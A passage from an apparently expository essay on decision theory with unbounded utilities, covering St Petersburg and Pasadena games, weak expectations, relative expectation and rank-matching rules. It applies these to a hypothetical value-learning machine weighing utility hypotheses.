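| Bet 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 |
| All bets together | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 4 also pays 45 if the first heads comes on toss 5, and the pattern continues forever. Bet 1 has an expectation of −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4, bet 2 of 1/8, and bet 3 of 1/16. Each bet improves the agent's position whichever others it has accepted, but an agent that accepts them all loses 1 however the coin lands. If utility were bounded, the prizes could not keep growing fast enough to make every bet attractive.

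The book is weaker evidence of irrationality than Lin's journey. As Russell and Isaacs note, puzzles like McGee's offer infinitely many strategies, each worse than some other. Here, adding any missing bet improves a set of bets, but accepting nothing is better than accepting everything. No set is best, so it is hard to blame the agent for choosing one that could be improved. Lin, by contrast, could have stayed at home, and no other plan was sure to do better.

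### Timid, reckless or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that ranking even very simple lotteries requires an uncomfortable choice, without the infinite lotteries or infinite sets of bets behind the sure losses. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to exchange the ticket for one that gives ten times as many years with 0.999 times the probability. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and predictably dies.

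Each exchange looks like an improvement. If every one is, and betterness is transitive, then the last ticket is better than a certain year of life. The general argument leaves three possibilities:

- A *reckless* theory accepts what Wilkinson calls fanaticism: however small the chance, a chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than any given payoff for certain.
- A *timid* theory holds that in some cases no finite payoff, however large, would make up for a slight drop in probability.
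- An *intransitive* theory can hold that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

Under expected utility theory, recklessness about a good means that the good's utility has no upper limit, and timidity means that it has one. Beckstead and Thomas challenge timidity with an example in which little is at risk, so timidity can't be defended here by saying that even a slight risk of losing something enormous matters a great deal. Suppose a mechanism has a one-in-ten chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. A new version saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it fails and saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each version is intuitively much better than the last, since it almost always saves ten times as many people and never saves more than one fewer. But after a thousand steps the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives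 with a probability of 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory that ranks the original mechanism at least as high as this one must deny that every step is an improvement. Agents with bounded utility functions also face other problems, including sensitivity to distant events that they cannot affect.

Recklessness produces a version of the St Petersburg game, even without expected utility theory. For any good payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a half chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a quarter chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A lottery that gives each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is better than every payoff it can produce. If a lottery were always better than another when it was better than each of the other's possible outcomes, this lottery would be better than itself. That is impossible, so reckless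 preferences must violate this principle.

Recklessness about finite payoffs also lets infinite payoffs dominate decisions. If a tiny chance of a vast finite payoff is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite payoff is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and are right. They might still spend almost everything they have looking for one instead of building a finite utopia, because they are obsessed with the small chance that one is possible.

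A value learner's uncertainty may determine the choice. Suppose that an agent is unsure which of finitely many moral theories is right, that the agent and each theory rank simple lotteries by expected utility, and that the agent accepts any ranking on which all the theories agree. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that the agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, plus a constant. The weights are positive if the agent also prefers an option that is better under one theory and no worse under any other. They need not equal the agent's credences, and the argument doesn't assume that the theories share a scale of value. Any positive weight on a single reckless theory, however small, makes the agent reckless unless other theories happen to cancel it exactly.

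Beckstead and Thomas find all three possibilities hard to accept. They don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think it's fair to become more confident in that option because the other two face new objections.

### Ranking fewer lotteries

Christiano's proofs assume that the agent has preferences over every probability distribution. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) considers agents with preferences over only some distributions, or lotteries. It gives axioms that hold if and only if some utility function gives each of these lotteries a finite expectation and the agent prefers lotteries with higher expectations. The lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes, and the utility function may be unbounded. For example, a game that pays 2*n* if the first heads comes on toss *n* has no largest prize, but its expected payout is 4.

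The set of admitted lotteries must include all finite mixtures of its members, but it need not include all infinite ones, so it can leave out the lottery that turned out better than itself. A defender can compare this to integration. The sine function has an integral over every finite interval but none over the whole line, which does not imply that numbers must be bounded.

This answer is consistent, so unbounded utility is not contradictory in itself. But an agent doesn't choose which lotteries its actions produce. If the book-shelving machine has a prior of the kind de Blanc studied, and its utility function is computable and unbounded, every action leads to a lottery outside the admitted set. The restriction then has to apply to the machine's beliefs, so that it either assigns very low probabilities to high stakes or considers only finitely many outcomes at a time. The axioms don't settle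 whether such beliefs are reasonable.

### Rejecting dominance for infinite mixtures

Someone who wants to rank more lotteries can instead reject dominance for infinite mixtures and keep stochastic dominance. Under this weaker principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. It doesn't compare components, so describing the same lottery in two ways cannot make it better than itself. It also gives the right answer for the Altadena and Pasadena games. But Lin can respect stochastic dominance before and after the coin for B lands and still make her wasted journey.

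Some philosophers would not call that journey irrational. They think rationality governs one choice at a time, and that an agent's earlier and later selves are like two players who each act sensibly but do badly together. Russell and Isaacs reply that this view would equally undermine the sure-loss argument for the finite sure-thing principle. A defender of unbounded utility who relies on the finite principle needs another argument for it that doesn't extend to infinitely many events.

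Christiano has become more sympathetic to violating dominance, but added a result that replaces it with a condition about indifference. If an agent is indifferent between X and each of infinitely many lotteries, it should be indifferent between X and any mixture of them. This condition leads to a contradiction for a lottery with outcomes worth 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The value of each outcome times its probability is alternately 1/2 and −1/2. Pairing the outcomes from the start gives a mixture of lotteries that are each as good as 0, so the whole lottery is as good as 0. Setting aside the first outcome and pairing the rest gives a half chance of 1 and otherwise something as good as 0, which is better than 0. Avoiding the contradiction requires giving up the indifference condition, transitivity, the assumption that outcomes can exactly offset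 each other, or the claim that a half chance of an improvement is itself an improvement.

### Doubting the test cases

Another reply is that St Petersburg games are weak evidence against any particular theory, because almost every theory gives strange answers about them. Principles that work well for finitely many possibilities may need exceptions for infinitely many. For instance, the sure-thing principle could exclude gambles that are worth more than any of their possible results, since learning the result of such a gamble is always a disappointment.

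This objection has some force against the results for values unbounded in one direction, where giving up dominance is odd but consistent. It is weaker against the results for values unbounded in both directions, because making an exception there means accepting that a mixture of options, each at least as good as 1, can be worse than 1 or not comparable with it. Treating these gambles as rare exceptions is also risky if they arise from ordinary beliefs about the size of the future, as in Wilkinson's model, or from a general prior over computable worlds.

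### Preferences that are not up for grabs

The last reply is that we cannot discard preferences just because they are inconvenient. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected to arguments for bounded utility on the grounds that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that there can be no limit to how much life is worth having. McGee, who discovered the Dutch book, still thought it "altogether unreasonable" to require a bounded scale. Such a scale would mean that, from some future date onwards, a thousand years of happiness are worth less than a chocolate bar today.

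Russell and Isaacs also discuss Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for a chance of enough extra years of life, however small the chance. His preferences seem fine to them, and they find similar preferences about saving large numbers of people even more compelling. But Methuselah's preferences would commit him to dominated plans and to paying to avoid information. After arguing for the countable sure-thing principle, Russell and Isaacs write that they are "not sure what to think."

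In the theories of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a utility function represents preferences between gambles, so a person whose preferences violate the axioms doesn't have an unbounded utility function of that kind. They may still have preferences about how long to live or how many people to save, which a value learner has to interpret as evidence. If its designers admit only bounded hypotheses, the learner will interpret that person's choices as those of someone whose utility has a very high bound.

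Christiano originally recommended that anyone who refuses to give up unbounded preferences should stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty and build a new account of preferences between uncertain situations. This would be a drastic change for any agent, and a value learner would also lose the weights it uses to average its utility hypotheses.

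## Valuing a gamble by its long-run average: weak expectations

Someone who rejects dominance for infinite mixtures can still look for a rule that assigns values to games without an expectation. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing a game by its average payoff over many plays. This average approaches the expectation for an ordinary gamble and, in a weaker sense, ln 2 for the Pasadena game.

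### Two ways for an average to settle

Suppose we play a game over and over, with independent results, and keep a running average of the payoffs. If the game has a finite expectation, the average converges to it with probability one, by the strong law of large numbers. This means that in almost every infinite run of plays, the average eventually enters any band around the expectation, however narrow, and stays there. The weak law gives only convergence in probability, which means that for any band, the chance that the average lies outside it after *n* plays falls to zero as *n* grows. Convergence in probability alone allows the average to keep leaving the band, however long play continues.

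Vallentyne and Lauwers note that a game's average payoff over repeated plays converges to a finite number with probability one only if that number is the game's expectation. Convergence in probability is a weaker condition, so more games meet it. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, called the number to which the average converges in probability the game's weak expectation, and showed that the Pasadena game has one.

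With probability one, the Pasadena average will at some point exceed any number we name, however large, and at some point fall below any number, however negative. Yet after a large fixed number of plays it is probably close to ln 2. Both are possible because huge payoffs are rare but keep occurring. A payoff of size *n* on the *n*th play moves the average by about 1, and the chance of a payoff at least that large is roughly 1/(n log₂ n). The sum of these chances over all *n* is infinite, so such payoffs recur forever. But the chance that any of the first *n* plays produced a payoff of size *n* or more is only about 1/log₂ n. That chance is about 6% for a million plays and about 3% for a billion.

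It therefore matters who decides when to stop. If the players fix a large number of plays in advance, a buyer who pays slightly more than ln 2 per play will very probably lose money overall, and one who pays slightly less will very probably make money. But a buyer who can quit at any time can wait for one of the upward swings. Easwaran observes, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that this buyer can almost certainly make as much profit as they like at any constant price.

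Easwaran's proposal relies on the case with a fixed number of plays. All the plays are alike, so he suggests that the price for many of them should also guide whether to play once. The Pasadena game is then worth ln 2 and the Altadena game 1 + ln 2, which puts them in the right order.

### The exact condition

A game with payoff X has a finite weak expectation μ if and only if it meets two conditions:

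- *x* × P(|X| > *x*) goes to zero as *x* grows. Vallentyne and Lauwers call this having thin tails.
- The truncated means converge to μ. To find the truncated mean at *x*, replace every payoff larger than *x* in absolute value with zero and take the expectation.

The thin-tail condition makes it unlikely that a single payoff dominates the average, since the chance that one of *n* plays pays more than *n* is at most *n* × P(|X| > *n*). The second condition settles where the average goes if no payoff dominates it. For the Pasadena game, the first few payoff sizes give these figures:

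| Size of payoff, *x* | 2 | 8/3 | 4 | 32/5 | 32/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a larger payoff | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| *x* times that chance | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Truncated mean | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

In general, the payoff for *k* tosses has size 2ᵏ/k, and the chance of a larger one is 1/2ᵏ, so their product is 1/k. Between one payoff size and the next, the product rises to at most 2/(k+1), which also goes to zero as *k* grows. The truncated means are the partial sums of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converge to ln 2. The weak expectation thus adds the terms in order of payoff size, although Nover and Hájek had argued that no order is special.

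The St Petersburg game fails the first condition. The chance of winning more than 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying any payoff by the chance of exceeding it gives 1, and the game has no finite weak expectation. Its average payoff over *m* plays grows roughly like log₂ *m*. Vallentyne and Lauwers extend the definition to allow an infinite weak expectation in such cases.

The Cauchy distribution, used above as a prior for the difference between two rewards, also fails the first condition. Its truncated means are all zero by symmetry, but *x* × P(|X| > *x*) tends to 2/π rather than 0. The average of any number of independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so increasing the number of plays does not make it more stable. The average is even less stable in the Aquila game, the model of the far future with tails like 1/|v|^1.5, where it spreads out roughly in proportion to the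 number of plays. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the future supports a distribution that several proposed extensions of expected value theory cannot evaluate.

Weak expectations can be fragile even where they exist. In one of Vallentyne and Lauwers's examples, the gains of the Pasadena game are 1% larger and the losses stay the same. The tails are still thin, but the truncated means now include an extra 0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …), which grows without limit. The 1% change in the gains thus raises the value from 0.69 to infinity. Nobody playing the game could ever notice this growth, because the extra term reaches 1 only when payoffs out to about toss 10⁸⁶ are included.

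In other games, the truncated means never converge. Vallentyne and Lauwers keep the payoff sizes of the Pasadena game but choose the signs so that the truncated means keep oscillating between 0 and 1. They assign this game the interval from 0 to 1 as its value. This makes the game better than any certain loss and no better than a certain gain of 1, but the interval doesn't determine how it compares with a certain gain of a half. A version of the St Petersburg game with equally likely gains and losses of each size gets the interval from minus infinity to infinity, which places no limits on its value.

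### Principal values

Easwaran later examined a stronger rule in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014). Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, describes the rule as valuing a gamble at the limit of its truncated means, called the principal value, without requiring thin tails.

Principal values cover some games that weak expectations do not. Bartha (2016) proved in *Making Do Without Expectations* that some games similar to the Pasadena game have no weak expectation. One of them, the Arroyo game, has an *n*th outcome with probability 1/(n(n+1)) and a payoff of size *n* + 1, positive for odd *n* and negative for even *n*. The truncated means again approach ln 2, so the principal value is ln 2. But the chance of a payoff larger in size than *n* + 1 is 1/(n+1). Multiplying this chance by *n* + 1 always gives 1, so the long-run average does not converge.

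A principal value can depend on where we place the zero of the utility scale. In the game with gains and losses of 4, 8, 16 and so on, a gain of 2ᵏ and a loss of 2ᵏ each have probability 1/2ᵏ. If we cut off gains and losses at the same size, every truncated mean is zero. But if we add 1 to every payoff, a cut-off at 2ᵏ excludes the gain of 2ᵏ + 1 and includes the loss of 2ᵏ − 1, which contributes about −1 to the mean. The truncated mean is then close to 0, while with a cut-off just above 2ᵏ + 1 it is close to 1. It keeps moving between these values as the cut-off grows, so the shifted game has no principal value.

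This would be a serious fault in a rule for choosing actions, since the zero of a utility function is arbitrary. Easwaran identified a condition that prevents it, which Meacham calls stable tails. For some small positive ε, the difference between *x* × P(|X| > *x*) evaluated at *n* − ε and at *n* + ε must go to zero as *n* grows. When this condition holds, adding a constant to every payoff raises the principal value by the same constant. The Arroyo game, the Cauchy distribution and the Aquila game all satisfy it.

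The symmetric Cauchy and Aquila games both have a principal value of zero, but only because their gains and losses balance exactly. If gains in the far tail of the Aquila game were 1% more probable than losses of the same size, the truncated means would go to infinity. A speculative model of the future can hardly establish that the two tails match exactly. Wilkinson nevertheless holds that a strong enough extension of expected value theory can evaluate the problematic distribution, and might save moral views that add up value without limit.

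Principal values also lack the original motivation for weak expectations. The average payoff over a long run of Arroyo games does not settle near ln 2, so a seller could not expect to break even at that price. Meacham finds the rule plausible but reports that Easwaran was agnostic because he had no principled argument for it.

### Which unlikely results to ignore

Sprenger and Heesen object that the long run doesn't justify even the weaker rule. Suppose a buyer pays 0.80 per play for a huge, fixed number of Pasadena games. The seller will very probably profit, but there is a small chance ε that the average will be far from ln 2. Those who argue for selling ignore that chance, much as we ignore the risk of a crash when we board a plane.

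The average of *n* plays is itself a game without an expectation, so its value depends on which results we ignore. Suppose we may ignore any set of results whose total probability is below ε. If we ignore only the runs with the lowest averages, the remaining losses are bounded but the gains are not, so the expectation is infinite. Ignoring only the runs with the highest averages makes it minus infinity, and other choices give values in between. Sprenger and Heesen conclude that the rule replaces an arbitrary order of adding with an arbitrary choice of which results to ignore.

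A defender might reply that the average stays close to ln 2 with high probability for every sufficiently large *n*, so the particular run length doesn't matter. Sprenger and Heesen answer that the same trick works for each of those *n*. A defender might also insist on treating high and low results alike. Sprenger and Heesen consider this circular, because it assumes that one way of ignoring results is privileged, which is what the rule was supposed to show.

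Easwaran's rule is well defined because the averages can have only one limit in probability, whereas a freely chosen order of summation can give different values. But that does not make the rule a good guide to choice. When a gamble has an ordinary expectation, sufficiently improbable results contribute almost nothing to it, so ignoring them is harmless. In the Pasadena game, they contribute infinite amounts in both directions. The payoffs are already in units of utility, so an agent that cares about utility has no obvious reason to disregard improbable results.

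Sprenger and Heesen show that the rule does work for many plays if payoffs are in money and utility is bounded. Their theorem covers a finite group of agents whose utility for money is continuous, bounded and always rising. An agent's price for the average of *n* plays is the amount of money whose utility equals the expected utility of that average. As *n* grows, every agent's price approaches the weak expectation.

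The proof bounds the effect of the ignored results on expected utility. If utility never exceeds C in absolute value, a result with probability ε can change it by at most 2Cε. With the remaining probability, the average is close to μ, so its utility is close to the utility of μ. Both errors vanish as *n* grows.

The agents may still disagree about a single play. An agent with utility *x*/(1 + |*x*|) would pay about 0.29 for one Pasadena game, while an agent with utility *x*/(100 + |*x*|) would pay about 0.68, because the second agent's utility levels off at much larger payoffs. Sprenger and Heesen think such disagreement is reasonable. They also point out that the agents need not agree about the *total* from *n* games, since bounded utility does not rise in proportion to the payoff.

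Their theorem restores the rule only for agents with bounded utilities. A value learner with bounded utilities doesn't need the rule, because every action already has an ordinary expectation.

### From many plays to one

*Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander 2011) also challenges Easwaran's step from repeated plays to a single play. It uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth, and that we should not rely on it without further information about the game.

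It is easy to construct a game that has a positive weak expectation but that a player would almost certainly lose over any realistic number of plays. Suppose a player almost always loses 1, but with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰ plays a Pasadena game with every payoff multiplied by 2¹⁰². The weak expectation is about 4 × 0.69 − 1, or 1.8. Someone who played once a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly lose 1 every time.

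A defender of ordinary expectations faces similar cases, since a one-in-2¹⁰⁰ chance of winning 2¹⁰² also has an expectation of 4. But they can appeal to axioms about preference, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which do not mention repetition. The case for weak expectations relies on long-run averages, so it is more open to objection when a gamble will not be repeated enough times for the average to settle. Even in the original Pasadena game, it would take something like 10³⁰⁰ plays to be 99% sure of an average within 0.1 of ln 2.

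In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover call for new axioms as well as a new way to compute a price. They treat Fine's result, that the standard axioms permit preferring Pasadena to Altadena, as a reductio of the standard theory. They also discuss Easwaran's proposal but, according to Sprenger and Heesen, reach no final verdict on it.

### Averaging over utility hypotheses

Weak expectations could stop a single Pasadena hypothesis from making a value learner's whole average undefined. Let Xᵢ be the uncertain value of an action if hypothesis Uᵢ is right, and let X be its value when we are uncertain about the hypothesis too. With finitely many hypotheses,

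*x* × P(|X| > *x*) = w₁ × *x* × P(|X₁| > *x*) + w₂ × *x* × P(|X₂| > *x*) + …

If every hypothesis gives the action thin tails, each term on the right goes to zero, and so does the left side. The truncated mean of X is likewise the weighted average of the truncated means of the Xᵢ. The weak expectation of the mixture is therefore

μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

For the book-shelving machine, the Pasadena hypothesis then adds less than a millionth to the value of each action, and reordering the terms cannot give immediate shelving a higher value than asking.

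Vallentyne and Lauwers make the same point about an example from Hájek and Michael Smithson, in which a tiny credence in a Pasadena game keeps someone from choosing between pizza and Chinese food.

The problem returns if any hypothesis with positive weight fails the thin-tail condition, however small that weight is. The mixture then fails the condition too, because none of the terms in the equation for *x* × P(|X| > *x*) is negative, so they cannot cancel. A one-in-a-million weight on the Aquila game is enough. So is a computable, unbounded hypothesis combined with a prior of the kind de Blanc studied, since there are then arbitrarily large utilities for which probability times utility is at least 1.

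A mixture of infinitely many hypotheses can lack a finite weak expectation even when every hypothesis gives the action an ordinary finite expectation. This happens in the earlier example with theories T and R. Each amplification gives action A a definite value, but the values 2, 4, 8 and so on have probabilities proportional to those of a St Petersburg game.

The mixture can also have a weak expectation that differs from the weighted average of its components' expectations. Suppose we divide the possible results of the Pasadena game into groups, each with two odd numbers of tosses and one even number, as in the rearrangement that gave 1.5 ln 2. Suppose also that each group has its own utility hypothesis, weighted by the group's probability, under which the action is a lottery over that group's payoffs.

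| Tosses in the group | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 6, 9, 11 | 8, 13, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the hypothesis | 0.875 | 0.102 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Value of the action under it | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.96 | 4.58 |

The values keep rising in later groups. Each hypothesis involves only three payoffs, so these values are ordinary expectations, and their weighted average is 1.5 ln 2, about 1.04. But the whole mixture is the Pasadena game, which has a weak expectation of 0.69. A machine that used the weak expectation would therefore prefer a guaranteed 0.90 to the action, although the action is worth more than 0.90 under every hypothesis. Learning which hypothesis was right would reverse that preference, whichever one it was.

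This violates the countable sure-thing principle in a choice between a sure thing and a game that supposedly has a definite price. Vallentyne finds the rule for finite weak expectations compelling in general, including in cases like this, but Lauwers accepts it only for lotteries with one stage. A value learner's lottery has two stages, because its outcome depends on which hypothesis is right and on what happens in the world.

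### The true utility function is drawn only once

The papers on weak expectations deal with games whose payoffs are known, not with uncertainty about values. The long-run argument doesn't seem to carry over to that case, because it needs independent plays, and a value learner that repeats a choice does not get a new true utility function each time.

Suppose the book-shelving machine shelves a thousand collections by author without asking, and the owner's wishes stay the same throughout. The average value is 1 if the owner wants the books arranged by author and 0.2 if by subject. Adding more collections does not bring the average closer to the machine's figure of 0.68. The results are independent given either hypothesis about the owner's wishes, but the machine's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true affects all of them together.

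The Pasadena hypothesis combines both kinds of uncertainty. If the hypothesis is true and the owner's daughter tosses a new coin every night, the average payoff over many nights will probably be close to ln 2. Since the coin is worth nothing on any night if the hypothesis is false, the weight of one in a million is not the proportion of nights on which the coin matters. The long-run average can therefore support a value of ln 2 *given* the hypothesis, but multiplying that value by the weight needs a separate justification.

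When all the uncertainty is about values, averaging over repetitions does not reduce it. Suppose the result of an action is certain, and hypothesis Uₖ, with weight 1/2ᵏ, gives that result the Pasadena payoff for *k* tosses. The weak expectation of this distribution is again ln 2. But every repetition has the same unknown value, so the average after a million repetitions has exactly the same distribution as the value of a single one, with the same infinite positive and negative parts.

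If there were instead many machines, each in a world with its own independently drawn true utility function, their average utility would converge in probability to ln 2 as their number grew. But no machine would receive that average, and a machine's owner has no reason to care how machines with other owners would fare under other values. The average also requires a common scale for all the utility functions, which the machine's evidence may not provide.

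A better reply is that a machine faces many different questions about value. Its mistakes about books, music and gardens may be independent, in which case they could average out even though each question has a fixed answer. This can work when the stakes are similar, but independence is not enough when the stakes can grow without limit. Pruss (2022) points out that accepting bets with positive expectations can be disastrous in an infinite run if the conditions of the law of large numbers fail. One such condition limits how fast the variances of the bets may grow.

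For example, let the *n*th bet win 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise lose 1/2. The bets are independent, and each has an expectation above 1/2. But the chances of winning add up to 1 over the infinite sequence, so with probability 1 the player wins only finitely many bets, and the average result approaches a loss of 1/2 per bet.

Many questions about value also affect every choice. If a machine is unsure whether to accept a theory or a version of it with every value multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰, the answer changes the stakes wherever the theory applies. A mistake about this does not average out across different kinds of choices.

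## Comparing options without giving each a value

An agent choosing between two actions only needs to know which is better, not how much each is worth. The difference between their utilities can have a definite expectation even when neither utility has one. The philosopher Mark Colyvan built a decision theory on this observation in 2008.

### Relative expectation

To find the relative expectation of option A over option B, we go through the possible states of the world, multiply each state's probability by the amount by which A's payoff exceeds B's in that state, and add the results. On Colyvan's theory, A is better if the total is positive. When the Altadena and Pasadena games use the same coin, Altadena pays one unit more whatever the number of tosses, so its relative expectation over Pasadena is

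½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + … = 1

All the terms are positive and their sum is finite, so Altadena is better by exactly 1 regardless of the order in which we add the terms.

The method also compares options of infinite value. Vallentyne and Lauwers consider a St Petersburg game that pays 0.2 less than usual if the first toss lands heads and 1 more otherwise. Neither version is better in every state, but the new one has a relative expectation of −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. This means that a player holding the ordinary ticket should be willing to pay up to 0.4 to exchange it, not that the new game's value is infinity plus 0.4.

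For a value learner, a state has to specify which utility hypothesis is right as well as what happens in the world. Under the book-shelving machine's third hypothesis, only the coin that the owner's daughter tosses matters, and it falls the same way whatever the machine does. The comparison between asking the owner first and shelving the books by author at once looks like this:

| State | Probability | Ask first | Shelve at once | Difference |
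|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner wants author, machine hears correctly | 0.54 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Owner wants author, machine mishears | 0.06 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Owner wants subject, machine hears correctly | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Owner wants subject, machine mishears | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Only the coin matters | 0.000001 | Pasadena payoff | same payoff | 0 |

(The first four probabilities should each be lower by one part in a million.) The relative expectation of asking is 0.14, the difference between the values of 0.82 and 0.68 that the machine computed before it had the third hypothesis. No reordering can change this figure. Any arbitrary constant that a hypothesis adds to every outcome likewise cancels in every state.

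### When the actions change the gamble

The cancellation requires the actions to give the same result as each other in every state under the unbounded hypothesis. Suppose asking the owner a question raises the chance that the daughter tosses the coin by one percentage point. Under the third hypothesis, the difference between the two actions is then a 1% chance of a Pasadena game, and its expectation is undefined. Relative expectation also can't compare a Pasadena game with doing nothing, because the difference between them is the game itself.

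The question causes this problem even if it only delays the daughter by a second, because she would then probably toss the coin slightly differently, and a different number of tosses would decide the payoff. The two actions then lead to separate Pasadena games with the same probabilities, and the difference between their payoffs again has infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses. Meacham makes this objection using an Altadena game and a Pasadena game played with different coins. Altadena still looks better, but the relative expectation is undefined.

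The formula also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the probability of any state. When it does, the formula doesn't apply unless we can redescribe the states so that their probabilities no longer depend on the choice. Ordinary expected utility can handle these cases, so Colyvan's theory loses some easy comparisons even though it allows the hard ones.

Relative expectation also doesn't help in the example with theories T and R, or under a prior over all computable environments, because the positive and negative differences between actions still both have infinite sums.

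### The long-run average of a difference

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine Colyvan's theory with weak expectations, the numbers to which long-run averages converge in probability. They compare two options by the weak expectation of the difference between them. A 1% chance of a Pasadena game has a weak expectation of 0.0069, so a slightly higher chance that the daughter will toss the coin becomes negligible again. The method also works when two Pasadena games use separate coins, because the average payoff of each game approaches ln 2 and the average difference therefore approaches zero.

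The combination ranks some options that neither theory can rank alone. If we add the Pasadena payoffs to those of a St Petersburg game using the same coin, the original game and the new one both have infinite weak expectations, and their relative expectation is undefined. The difference between them is a Pasadena game, so Vallentyne and Lauwers hold that the new one is better by ln 2. They also apply their interval values to differences, so one option can be between 0 and 1 units better than another.

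Vallentyne and Lauwers's principle leaves many pairs of options incomparable, including some that look equally good. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two tickets is valid, and the valid one then pays 4, 8, 16 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The tickets offer identical chances of identical prizes. But the long-run average of the difference between their payoffs never settles, so Vallentyne and Lauwers hold that neither ticket is better and that they are not equally good either. Adding 1,000 to every payoff of one ticket would not change this verdict, because the average still wouldn't settle. Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively suggest that no sound principle goes further than theirs.

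### Matching outcomes by rank

It is hard to believe that 1,000 extra units leave the two tickets incomparable. Meacham's Difference Minimizing Theory avoids this result by ignoring which state produces which payoff. It orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares outcomes of the same rank. For example, it compares the worst 10% of one option's results with the worst 10% of the other's, and the median with the median. The ticket with the bonus is then better by exactly 1,000, and the Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game by 1 even when the two games use different coins.

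Matching by rank also works when an action changes the probabilities. In Meacham's example, a small bet wins or loses 1 on a fair coin. A big bet wins or loses 2, and a friend who hears about it will use a coin that gives a two-thirds chance of winning. In the lowest third of results, the big bet loses 2 and the small one loses 1. In the next sixth, the big bet wins 2 while the small one still loses 1. In the top half, they win 2 and 1. The big bet's advantage is

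⅓ × (−1) + ⅙ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2/3

which is also the difference between their ordinary expectations.

If the gains and the losses among these matched differences each add up to infinity, Meacham drops the differences above a certain size, adds up the rest and raises the cut-off without limit, provided that the tails are stable in Easwaran's sense. If the total never settles but eventually stays above zero, the first option is still better under the same condition. Some pairs remain unranked, such as getting nothing and playing a St Petersburg game in which a final coin toss decides whether the player wins or pays the prize. Meacham's theory permits either choice.

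The theory also ranks actions A and B in the example with T and R. If the two families of amplifications have equal weight, A and B offer the same chances of the same values and are equally good. If the machine gives T's family 51% and R's 49%, every high value is more probable under A, and A comes out infinitely better. The machine should then give up any finite amount of value to act on the theory it finds very slightly more credible, which few designers would want.

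Another cost appears when someone offers a St Petersburg player double or nothing on a fair coin.

| Payoff | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the St Petersburg game | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Chance after double or nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The rows differ only in the first two columns, so accepting the offer is worse than declining by ½ × 2 = 1, although the offer looks fair for every prize the player could have won. Meacham accepts this and concludes that we can replace one prize, or finitely many, with fair double-or-nothing gambles, but not infinitely many at once.

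In a value learner, uncertainty between two equally weighted utility hypotheses could take the place of the final coin, with one hypothesis doubling every prize and the other making it worthless. Dewey's formula averages over the hypotheses first, so each history is worth the original prize and accepting the offer makes no difference. If we match pairs of histories and hypotheses by rank, accepting the offer is worse by 1. Designers who adopt Meacham's rule would still have to decide whether to apply it to histories, with utilities already averaged over the hypotheses, or to history-hypothesis pairs.

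### Must options with the same chances be equally good?

Meacham's theory implies that two options are equally good if they have the same probabilities of the same values. This principle, stochastic equivalence, seems beyond dispute, and any theory that defines preferences over probability distributions assumes it. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that stochastic equivalence conflicts with other attractive principles when payoffs are unbounded. They extend Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherence, which starts from the prices an agent considers fair for gambles.

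Let X be a St Petersburg game. Options Y and Z also depend on a second fair coin. Y pays twice X's prize if that coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. Z swaps these two payoffs.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Y if the second coin lands heads, Z if tails | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Y if the second coin lands tails, Z if heads | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

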